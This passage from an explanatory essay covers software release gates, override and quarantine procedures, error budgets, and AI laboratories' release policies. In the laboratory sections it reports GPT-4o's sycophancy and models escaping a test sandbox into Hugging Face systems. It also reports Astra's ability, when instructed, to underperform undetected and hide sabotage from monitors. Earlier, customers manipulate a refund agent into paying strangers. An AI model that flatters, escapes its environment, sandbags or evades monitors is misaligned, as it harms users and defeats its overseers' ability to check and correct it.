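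If developers investigate every failure, the sensitive check is better, although only about one in 126 of its failures is genuine. It would pay for itself if it prevented a loss of more than about $62,000. But developers are unlikely to investigate the 125th false alarm as carefully as the first. If they come to dismiss nine failures in ten without looking, the selective check is worth five times as much as the sensitive one. The dismissal rates are invented, and the table assumes that developers dismiss genuine and false failures equally often. A developer who can recognise the genuine ones would get more value from the sensitive check.

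Research on alarms gives some idea of what to expect. Designers often set the thresholds for safety alarms very low so that the alarms miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which the resulting frequent false alarms led people to respond more slowly and less often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies, cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, though many of those overrides were probably right. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded collision warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

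False alarms from one check can also make people ignore others. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considers testing donated blood for signs of an attack. Even if the test wrongly flagged only one clean donation in 10,000, it would produce about 1,390 false alarms a year and, assuming one attack a year, fewer than four true ones. The paper warns that staff might then give less attention to every screening result. Suppose the shop's other checks prevent $500,000 of losses per 1,000 releases, and the sensitive check leads developers to dismiss a fifth of the genuine failures those checks find. That would cost the shop $100,000, more than the $75,000 the sensitive check still brings in, so the shop would be better off without it.

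A sensitive check is therefore most useful when ignoring it takes effort or when investigating it is somebody's job. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that stopped doctors from repeating a laboratory test unless they phoned the laboratory. Doctors overrode only 3 percent of the alerts. The reported savings of about $184,000 over two years did not account for the time doctors spent on the calls. A strict block can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The review of prescribing alerts cites one that was almost impossible to bypass and caused clinically significant delays in treatment. If the shop's check wrongly blocked an urgent fix to an agent that was already paying strangers, the block would cost far more than $500.

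## Overrides, exceptions and inconclusive results

The drug alert that delayed treatment was tested in a randomized trial, which research on software release checks lacks. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to stop doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. In 2006 they began randomly assigning 1,981 clinicians to either a new alert or the existing practice, and they published the results in 2010. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the new alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the clinician had to call the pharmacy to do this.

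| Group | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Existing practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

After six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had waited for a drug they needed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from a control group was unethical. Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of the four patients. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people", so the two accounts may differ on whether a delay is itself a harm.

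Clinicians who saw the new alert held back 111 orders. At the control group's rate, they would have held back about 26, so the alert stopped about 85 more, with one delay for every 21 of those. These figures count orders, not bleeding, and an order that a doctor gave up on counts as a success even if the patient needed it. They therefore can't show whether patients were better off overall.

Doctors often override alerts that are easy to dismiss. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that clinicians override 79.8 percent of drug-interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3 percent to over 90 percent, so a team can't judge a check by its override rate alone. Becker's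 Hospital Review reports similar variation within one hospital, where about 60 percent of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2 percent of those concerning patients' kidney function were.

Alerts that people usually dismiss can still be useful. Almost all the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing. But the review also mentions an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. Surgical infections then rose, so obeying an alert may also do harm.

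### Unofficial exceptions

A delay tends to harm a software team less than it harms a patient, because the team can usually keep the old version running while it investigates. If the old version is causing the harm, developers will look for a way around the gate. The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's approach to keeping its services running, describes such workarounds. Operations teams add launch reviews with a check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", which switch on code that is already live, and "cherrypicks", which add single changes to an existing release. They also split up products so that fewer features need a review. This account is plausible, but it is based on experience and gives no counts.

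At the shop, a developer who can't get an urgent fix past the checks could edit the live prompt directly. An official exception at least records that a check failed and that someone decided to release anyway. But if every developer can grant an exception with a click, the blocking check becomes advisory.

The alert in Strom's trial made getting an exception both laborious and slow, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The shop can make exceptions laborious without making them slow by requiring a written explanation and a second person's approval, and making sure that the second person answers the phone at any hour.

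### The parts of an exception procedure

| Part | The shop's rule | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Someone other than the change's author approves it | The drug trial shows that a harder exception reduces overrides, but not who should approve one |
| Reason | The request names the failed scenarios and includes the transcripts | Hospital records show how little stock reasons reveal |
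| Expiry | The exception covers one version and ends at a set time | Professional custom |
| Repair | A named person fixes the cause | Professional custom |
| Total | Someone outside the team reviews all exceptions every month | Hospital studies show that counts mean little unless someone checks which overrides were right |

The reason is the part of an override that most easily becomes routine. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts in a year. Their most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33 percent), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27 percent). These reasons may have been true, but the record doesn't show whether anyone did the monitoring. If the shop offered "will fix later" as a menu option, its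 records wouldn't show whether anyone made the fix. Asking for the transcript is better because the developer has to open it first, although no experiment has shown that this improves the decision.

Some exceptions can be agreed in advance. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a Google template, stops releases of an unreliable service but exempts security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about how to apply it. The template also names its approver and sets a date, about a year later, for reviewing the whole policy. Exempting categories of changes prevents arguments during an emergency, but it also gives developers a reason to label an ordinary change a security fix, so a second person should confirm the label.

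### One blocked release from start to finish

The shop discovers that customers can persuade its live agent to send refunds to someone else's card. A developer adds a rule against this to the prompt. In the evaluation, the new version refuses every such request but fails the consent check in two of 30 scenarios, which blocks the release.

The developer reads both transcripts. In one, the customer wrote "go ahead" and the grader did not recognise this as consent. In the other, the agent did pay without asking. The developer sends both to the product manager on call and requests an exception.

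The manager first asks whether the shop can stop the harm without releasing anything. It could switch off the refund tool, but only two employees work at weekends and customers would wait for days. The manager therefore approves the new version on the condition that an employee confirms any refund above $50 until the version passes. The developer puts this limit in ordinary code, because an agent that sometimes ignores one line of its prompt may ignore another.

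The record contains the version, the two failed scenarios and the transcripts. It also includes the manager's reasoning that a refund without consent still goes to the right customer and the shop can usually correct it, while money sent to a stranger is probably lost. The exception ends at noon on Tuesday. Going back to the old prompt would be dangerous, so the record states that the shop will switch off the refund tool if no version has passed by then.

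On Monday, the person who maintains the evaluation corrects the grader and checks that it still catches the planted faults. The developer rewords the consent instruction. The next version passes, and the manager removes the $50 limit. The shop also adds conversations about other people's cards to the evaluation. Maiorano describes the same practice for the marketing assistant, where failures caught by the gate become new test scenarios.

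At the end of the month, a manager from another team finds that eight versions failed the consent check and five received exceptions. In four of the five, the grader had missed an informal "yes". Every approver had a sound reason, but each exception also removed the pressure to repair the grader. The manager then reads a sample of customer conversations from the five versions to check whether the approvers' reasons proved correct after the release.

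Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, recommend testing a policy on invented cases before adopting it, to find gaps and unclear wording. In this case, the exercise would have shown that the usual fallback, restoring the old version, was the most harmful option.

### When the evaluation can't decide

An evaluation may also produce too little evidence for either a pass or a failure. *AgentAssay* offers a formal rule for this. It runs each scenario repeatedly and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of pass rates that are compatible with the results. For a gate with a fixed threshold, the decisions are:

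| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The whole range reaches the threshold in every scenario, and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour |
| Block | The whole range is below the threshold in at least one scenario |
| Refer to a person | No scenario fails, but at least one is inconclusive or the coverage is too low |

With a pass-rate threshold of 85 percent, an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials is inconclusive, because its true pass rate could plausibly be between 79 and 96 percent. If it keeps passing 90 percent of trials, the result is still inconclusive after 100 trials but clears the threshold after 200.

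Reporting an inconclusive result is more honest than forcing a verdict, but it can create a lot of work for people. If each of 50 scenarios independently has a 5 percent chance of an inconclusive result and none fails, someone has to review about 92 percent of releases. *AgentAssay* suggests at most 30 trials per scenario for routine checks, describing this as enough to detect a 15-point drop from an earlier version. But under the fixed-threshold rule, 30 trials can't establish a 90 percent pass rate, because even 30 passes out of 30 leave the bottom of the range at about 89 percent.

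Teams under pressure can easily avoid these reviews. *AgentAssay* reports an inconclusive result to the CI server with a separate exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. The server treats this code as a failure by default, but a team can configure it as a warning, which lets the release go ahead without anyone deciding whether it should.

The experiments don't show how well the rule works in practice. They covered five models and three kinds of task, and 750 of the 7,605 trials ran in the gate's configuration. But the pass rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, so the experiments never tested the gate on an agent whose pass rate had fallen. A separate method, which compares features such as tool use and response length, detected changes in behaviour 86 percent of the time. Such changes may be harmless, however, and tests with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.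 Nobody measured what human reviewers did with the inconclusive cases.

No build in Maiorano's study received that gate's middle result, "hold", although some came close. The safety pass rate was 96 percent in nine runs, against a target of 95, and the slowest build had a response time of 14.6 seconds, against a limit of 15. If that build had been half a second slower, the engineers would have had to decide whether that justified delaying the release. The published pseudocode rejects a build if any measure falls below 70 percent of its target. This would reject the fastest builds unless the team first converts response time into a score where higher is better.

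A smaller part of the study gives some idea of how such reviews might turn out. Two people and a language model judged 60 individual answers with the gate's verdicts hidden. The gate had failed 20 of the answers and passed 40.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 83% | 0.36 |
| First person and gate | 67% | 0.17 |
| Second person and gate | 63% | 0.00 |
| Language model and gate | 63% | 0.13 |

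Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The second person's agreement with the gate therefore did not help confirm its verdicts. Much of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 failed answers were too slow, which nobody can see by reading them. The model accepted nine of those 16, as well as all four answers that had failed for other technical reasons. It also rejected nine answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

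Someone who reviews a held release needs to see both which measure failed and what the agent wrote. The two raters disagreed with each other on ten of the 60 answers, so a developer who can choose the approver has some influence over the verdict. The shop can avoid this by having whoever is on call decide. The raters judged single answers rather than whole releases, and there were only two of them, so the agreement rates may not apply to another team.

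### Quarantine for unreliable tests

If a test is flaky, meaning it fails at random, granting an exception each time wastes effort. Teams often quarantine such a test instead, so that it can't block a release while someone repairs it. Google had strong reasons to do this, because it uses tests to decide both whether developers may submit a change and whether a project is ready for release (Micco, 2016, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*). According to Talent500's *The Challenge of Flaky Tests at Google*, a Google tool monitors tests and automatically quarantines those that are too flaky.

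Google's developers can also mark a test as flaky, which then reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. This can hide real faults. For example, a refund agent that skips the consent question in half of its conversations would trigger a report only one time in eight.

A quarantined test should keep running. Mergify, which sells tools for managing merges, records every result of a quarantined test but doesn't let a failure affect the merge, so the team can see whether the test is getting better or worse. Mergify also warns that quarantine can become a "graveyard", where a test remains six months later because its repair ticket is still in a backlog. Trunk, another vendor, makes a similar point about teams without an established repair process. If the shop quarantines two of its 100 scenarios a month and repairs one, 12 scenarios will no longer be able to block a release after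 a year.

VirtusLab's *Flaky test quarantine* recommends that a team decide within two weeks whether to fix, rewrite or delete a quarantined test. rstest, a tool for running tests, keeps the list of quarantined tests in a file that the team stores with its code, so the file's history shows who added each test and when. The example in its documentation gives a repair ticket for each entry. One entry can cover every test in a test file, including reliable ones, so a reviewer should question broad entries. The two-week limit and the list with tickets are professional customs that are sensible and take little effort, but no measurement supports choosing two weeks over four.

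Trunk also advises teams to mark tests of critical behaviour as "never quarantine" and to accept the lost time when they become flaky. Better evidence for this caution comes from the Chromium records that Haben and colleagues analysed, where ignoring every test with a history of flakiness would have hidden most of the builds with apparent faults.

Before quarantining the consent scenario, the shop's team should read several failed transcripts, because the agent itself may be inconsistent. If the simulated customer crashed or the grader misread the answer, quarantine is reasonable, and an employee can read the transcripts by hand in the meantime. If the agent paid without asking, the team should fix the agent and leave the scenario in force.

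### Error budgets

Exceptions and quarantines concern particular checks. An error budget instead limits the total number of failures that a live service may have before its team must stop releasing features. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains the reasoning. Developers want to release quickly, while the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes, and without an agreed measure the outcome depends on who negotiates better. So product managers set a target, called a service level objective (SLO), for the share of requests that the service must handle successfully. The budget is whatever the target leaves over:

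error budget = 1 − SLO

In Thurgood's example, a service with a target of 99.9 percent successful requests receives a million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team stops all releases, apart from the exempt fixes, until the service is back within its target. Thurgood stresses that the freeze is meant to give the team permission to work on reliability, not to punish it. If a company-wide network problem caused the failures, developers may keep working on features during the freeze.

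According to Google, developers police themselves when the error budget runs low because they don't want to lose their next launch. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. Google's introduction to the subject says developers might not accept a freeze unless their managers require it. Google's *Implementing SLOs* therefore asks the organisation to commit to a written policy, and the people responsible for the service to agree beforehand that they can normally meet the target. Teams that struggle to launch features may also loosen the target. This may be the right decision, but it has the same effect as lowering a threshold after a failed check.

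Google's guidance differs on whether an exhausted error budget must lead to a freeze. Thurgood's template requires one. Tipton and Bramley describe an hour-long outage that affects half of all requests and uses 70 percent of a 30-day budget. Routine errors then push the total over the limit. If the engineers quickly find the cause and consider it unlikely to recur, releases continue. If nobody can explain the outage, feature releases stop after a week and resume once the outage is more than 30 days old or someone finds the cause.

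Google Cloud (2018) considers a service that uses up its whole monthly budget in one day. A strict rule would freeze releases for a month, which "may not be acceptable", so it advises the team to at least release far less often. Such exceptions are reasonable, but they bring back some of the negotiation that the budget was meant to replace. Google's finding that changes cause about 70 percent of its outages is a good reason to expect a freeze to help, but that figure does not measure the effect of freezes. The particular limits are set by convention.

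An agent team would also have more trouble counting its failures. Google's monitoring can record a failed request automatically, but a refund without consent looks like any other refund in the database. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund conversations a month and wants 99.5 percent to follow its policy, which gives it a budget of 50 violations. If a model grades every conversation and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it will report about 100 violations that never happened, twice the budget. An employee would have to confirm each reported violation before it counted.

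A budget also counts all failures equally unless the team separates them. Google contrasts a contacts service that fails to display some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else, and considers it appropriate to take down the whole service in the second case. The shop could give its agent a budget for clumsy answers and unnecessary transfers to staff, but switch off the refund tool after a single payment to a stranger, however much of the month's budget was left.

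## Release decisions at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory that releases a model under its own safety policy sets the limit on acceptable risk, judges whether the model is within that limit, and can rewrite the policy. The refund shop has the same powers over its agent, but a laboratory's model may reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the laboratories themselves, which explain their rules in detail but describe only a handful of decisions.

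### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area OpenAI defines two levels of ability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way, so it needs safeguards even during development.

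Several people have to act before a test result affects a release:

1. Staff run automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, considers the scores along with other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for further research first, such as laboratory experiments.
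3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

GitHub automatically blocks a merge when a required check fails, but a worrying score at OpenAI leads to a discussion, and the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considers the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, but objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

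Anthropic relies more on written argument. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on releases and further development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

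If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its trust must both approve it. This stricter rule is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a rival. The reports don't accompany every release, but Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

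Within months of the first version of Anthropic's framework in 2023, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar one, according to Anthropic (2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists features that such policies share, including a plan to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the company has adequate protections.

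### Rewriting the rules

Anthropic weakened its own version of that plan in February 2026, and its documents confirm the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place.

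Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Otherwise a delay is optional, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

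In its current policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In announcing the new version, Anthropic names three difficulties that together undermined the old policy. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided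 that this would defeat the purpose.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic announced the change openly. It turned much of what software developers would call a blocking check into an advisory one. The timing still invites suspicion, because two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of revisions that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. The rule may have become both unworkable and expensive, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

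Smaller revisions raise the same difficulty:

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows six months between full evaluations instead of three | Teams were rushing, and the latest round had finished three days late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops the "low" and "medium" risk levels | They played no part in its actual safety work |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | The main dangers didn't depend on employees stealing a model |
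| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | None stated |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Stops counting AI's contribution to research as crossing a threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to detect dramatic acceleration |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first put that security standard into force. Each reason is plausible, and some revisions made the policy stricter, including one in October 2024 that added a threshold for AI research. Developers who lower a coverage threshold to get a build through can also have good reasons. A laboratory's revision at least leaves a dated public record, which a changed setting on GitHub often doesn't.

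OpenAI's 2025 revision also dealt with competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The framework's wording is narrower, and allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

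### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these thresholds applied to OpenAI's best-documented mistake, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

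The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and experienced testers talked to the model. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it used those tests mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related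 problems.

The automated results for OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers noticed a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

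The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on that kind of feedback. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

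This was a false pass. No blocking check had failed, so nobody overrode one, and the testers' doubts were only advisory. OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

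The promise to test for sycophancy is the easiest of these to check, because a model can fail the test. The promise to act on qualitative doubts doesn't specify how strong a doubt must be or who decides. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If testers had doubts about most of those updates, blocking on doubts alone would have stopped many acceptable releases.

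### Slowing down Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from an evaluation that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

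The evaluation cannot be credited with the whole slowdown, because a real accident had already made OpenAI more cautious. In July, the company disclosed that other models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links to the accident. *Pacing model development* also says that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

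OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI hadn't published an earlier release date.

The evidence for the release included a test based on the Hugging Face accident. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

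OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. These tests show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do, but they make its good behaviour in other tests harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed the problem and still released Astra.

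The 2025 framework was also unfinished. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still planning the update. Some Astra training continued under the new security rules. OpenAI can argue that those rules were the required safeguards, but it was setting the standard and judging its own compliance within the same few weeks.

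OpenAI reports that the slowdown still caused great expense and delayed research. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This is much safer than configuring a CI server to treat an inconclusive result as a warning.

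Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need for a pause with its own models that month as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies were assessing different models, so both conclusions could be right. Anthropic's policy has also changed releases without stopping them. In May 2025, the company applied stronger protections against models helping with biological and chemical weapons, and it says it takes such precautions even when it isn't certain that a model has passed a threshold.

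### How these decisions differ from everyday CI

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while OpenStack's developers dealt with failed builds in more than 40,000 code reviews over a decade. Xu could measure whether a check separated good builds from bad ones because the service had hundreds of each. A laboratory with five releases a year has too few to measure this, and OpenAI has placed only one model, Astra, at the Critical level.

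Developers also rarely learn whether a block was justified. A bad release may become obvious within days, as it did with GPT-4o, but nobody will find out whether releasing Astra immediately with the old safeguards would have led to a serious attack. Managers therefore see the drawbacks of every delay but almost never the harm it prevented, which gives them a reason to loosen the rules even if the rules are working. A laboratory can partly make up for this by planting faults and re-enacting accidents. OpenAI tested its existing production safeguards against the Hugging Face accident and concluded that they would have prevented it.

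How long a fix takes depends on what went wrong. OpenAI could replace the GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the previous version. With Astra, OpenAI had to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests models before it could resume much of the work. Such delays are harder to accept when investors are watching, and Axios notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer.

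In some ways a laboratory is better placed than a product team to respond well to a blocked release. Its release decisions are rare enough for senior people to read the evidence, and they are less likely than the staff who answer the 30-minute alarms to stop taking blocks seriously after hundreds of false ones. A laboratory also risks losing employees if it makes a bad decision. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

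### What outsiders can enforce

State laws add duties that a company can't remove by editing its own policy. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises two of these laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a published framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

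Both laws leave the company to write its own framework. They mainly make a release gate harder to ignore quietly, since SB 53 also allows fines for breaking a published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet such requirements. OpenAI (2026) says its legal framework draws on the Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices the law does not require. A state may therefore be unable to enforce some promises in the voluntary policy.

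An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. A company could pass such a review and still release a dangerous model if its threshold was too lenient.

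METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026 and assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment (their tendency to pursue goals that people didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

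A reader of the public report could not have discovered that last point. But METR had no power to stop anything, so its review was an advisory check. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report after the executives approve it, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release, so a review on Anthropic's timetable could easily have come too late.

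OpenAI has begun to give outsiders earlier access. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. This would require a check before training as well as before release, though OpenAI describes the most rigorous form of such documentation as a distant goal.

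The best argument for leaving the decision to companies is that nobody yet knows how to write a good threshold. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its definition of automated research and admits that the term is hard to define. If a law had fixed the 2023 version, companies might have spent their effort satisfying an obsolete test, much as developers interviewed by Zampetti and colleagues worked to meet quality gates that a client had dictated. Companies also know their own models best and can act overnight, as OpenAI did with Astra.

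This is a good reason not to write test scores into law, but a weaker reason to let the company alone judge the evidence. Freedman expects the strength of companies' efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Outside reviewers would find verification just as hard, but they wouldn't lose sales by asking for another month of tests. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone also supports a rule that binds its rivals. Anthropic writes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.
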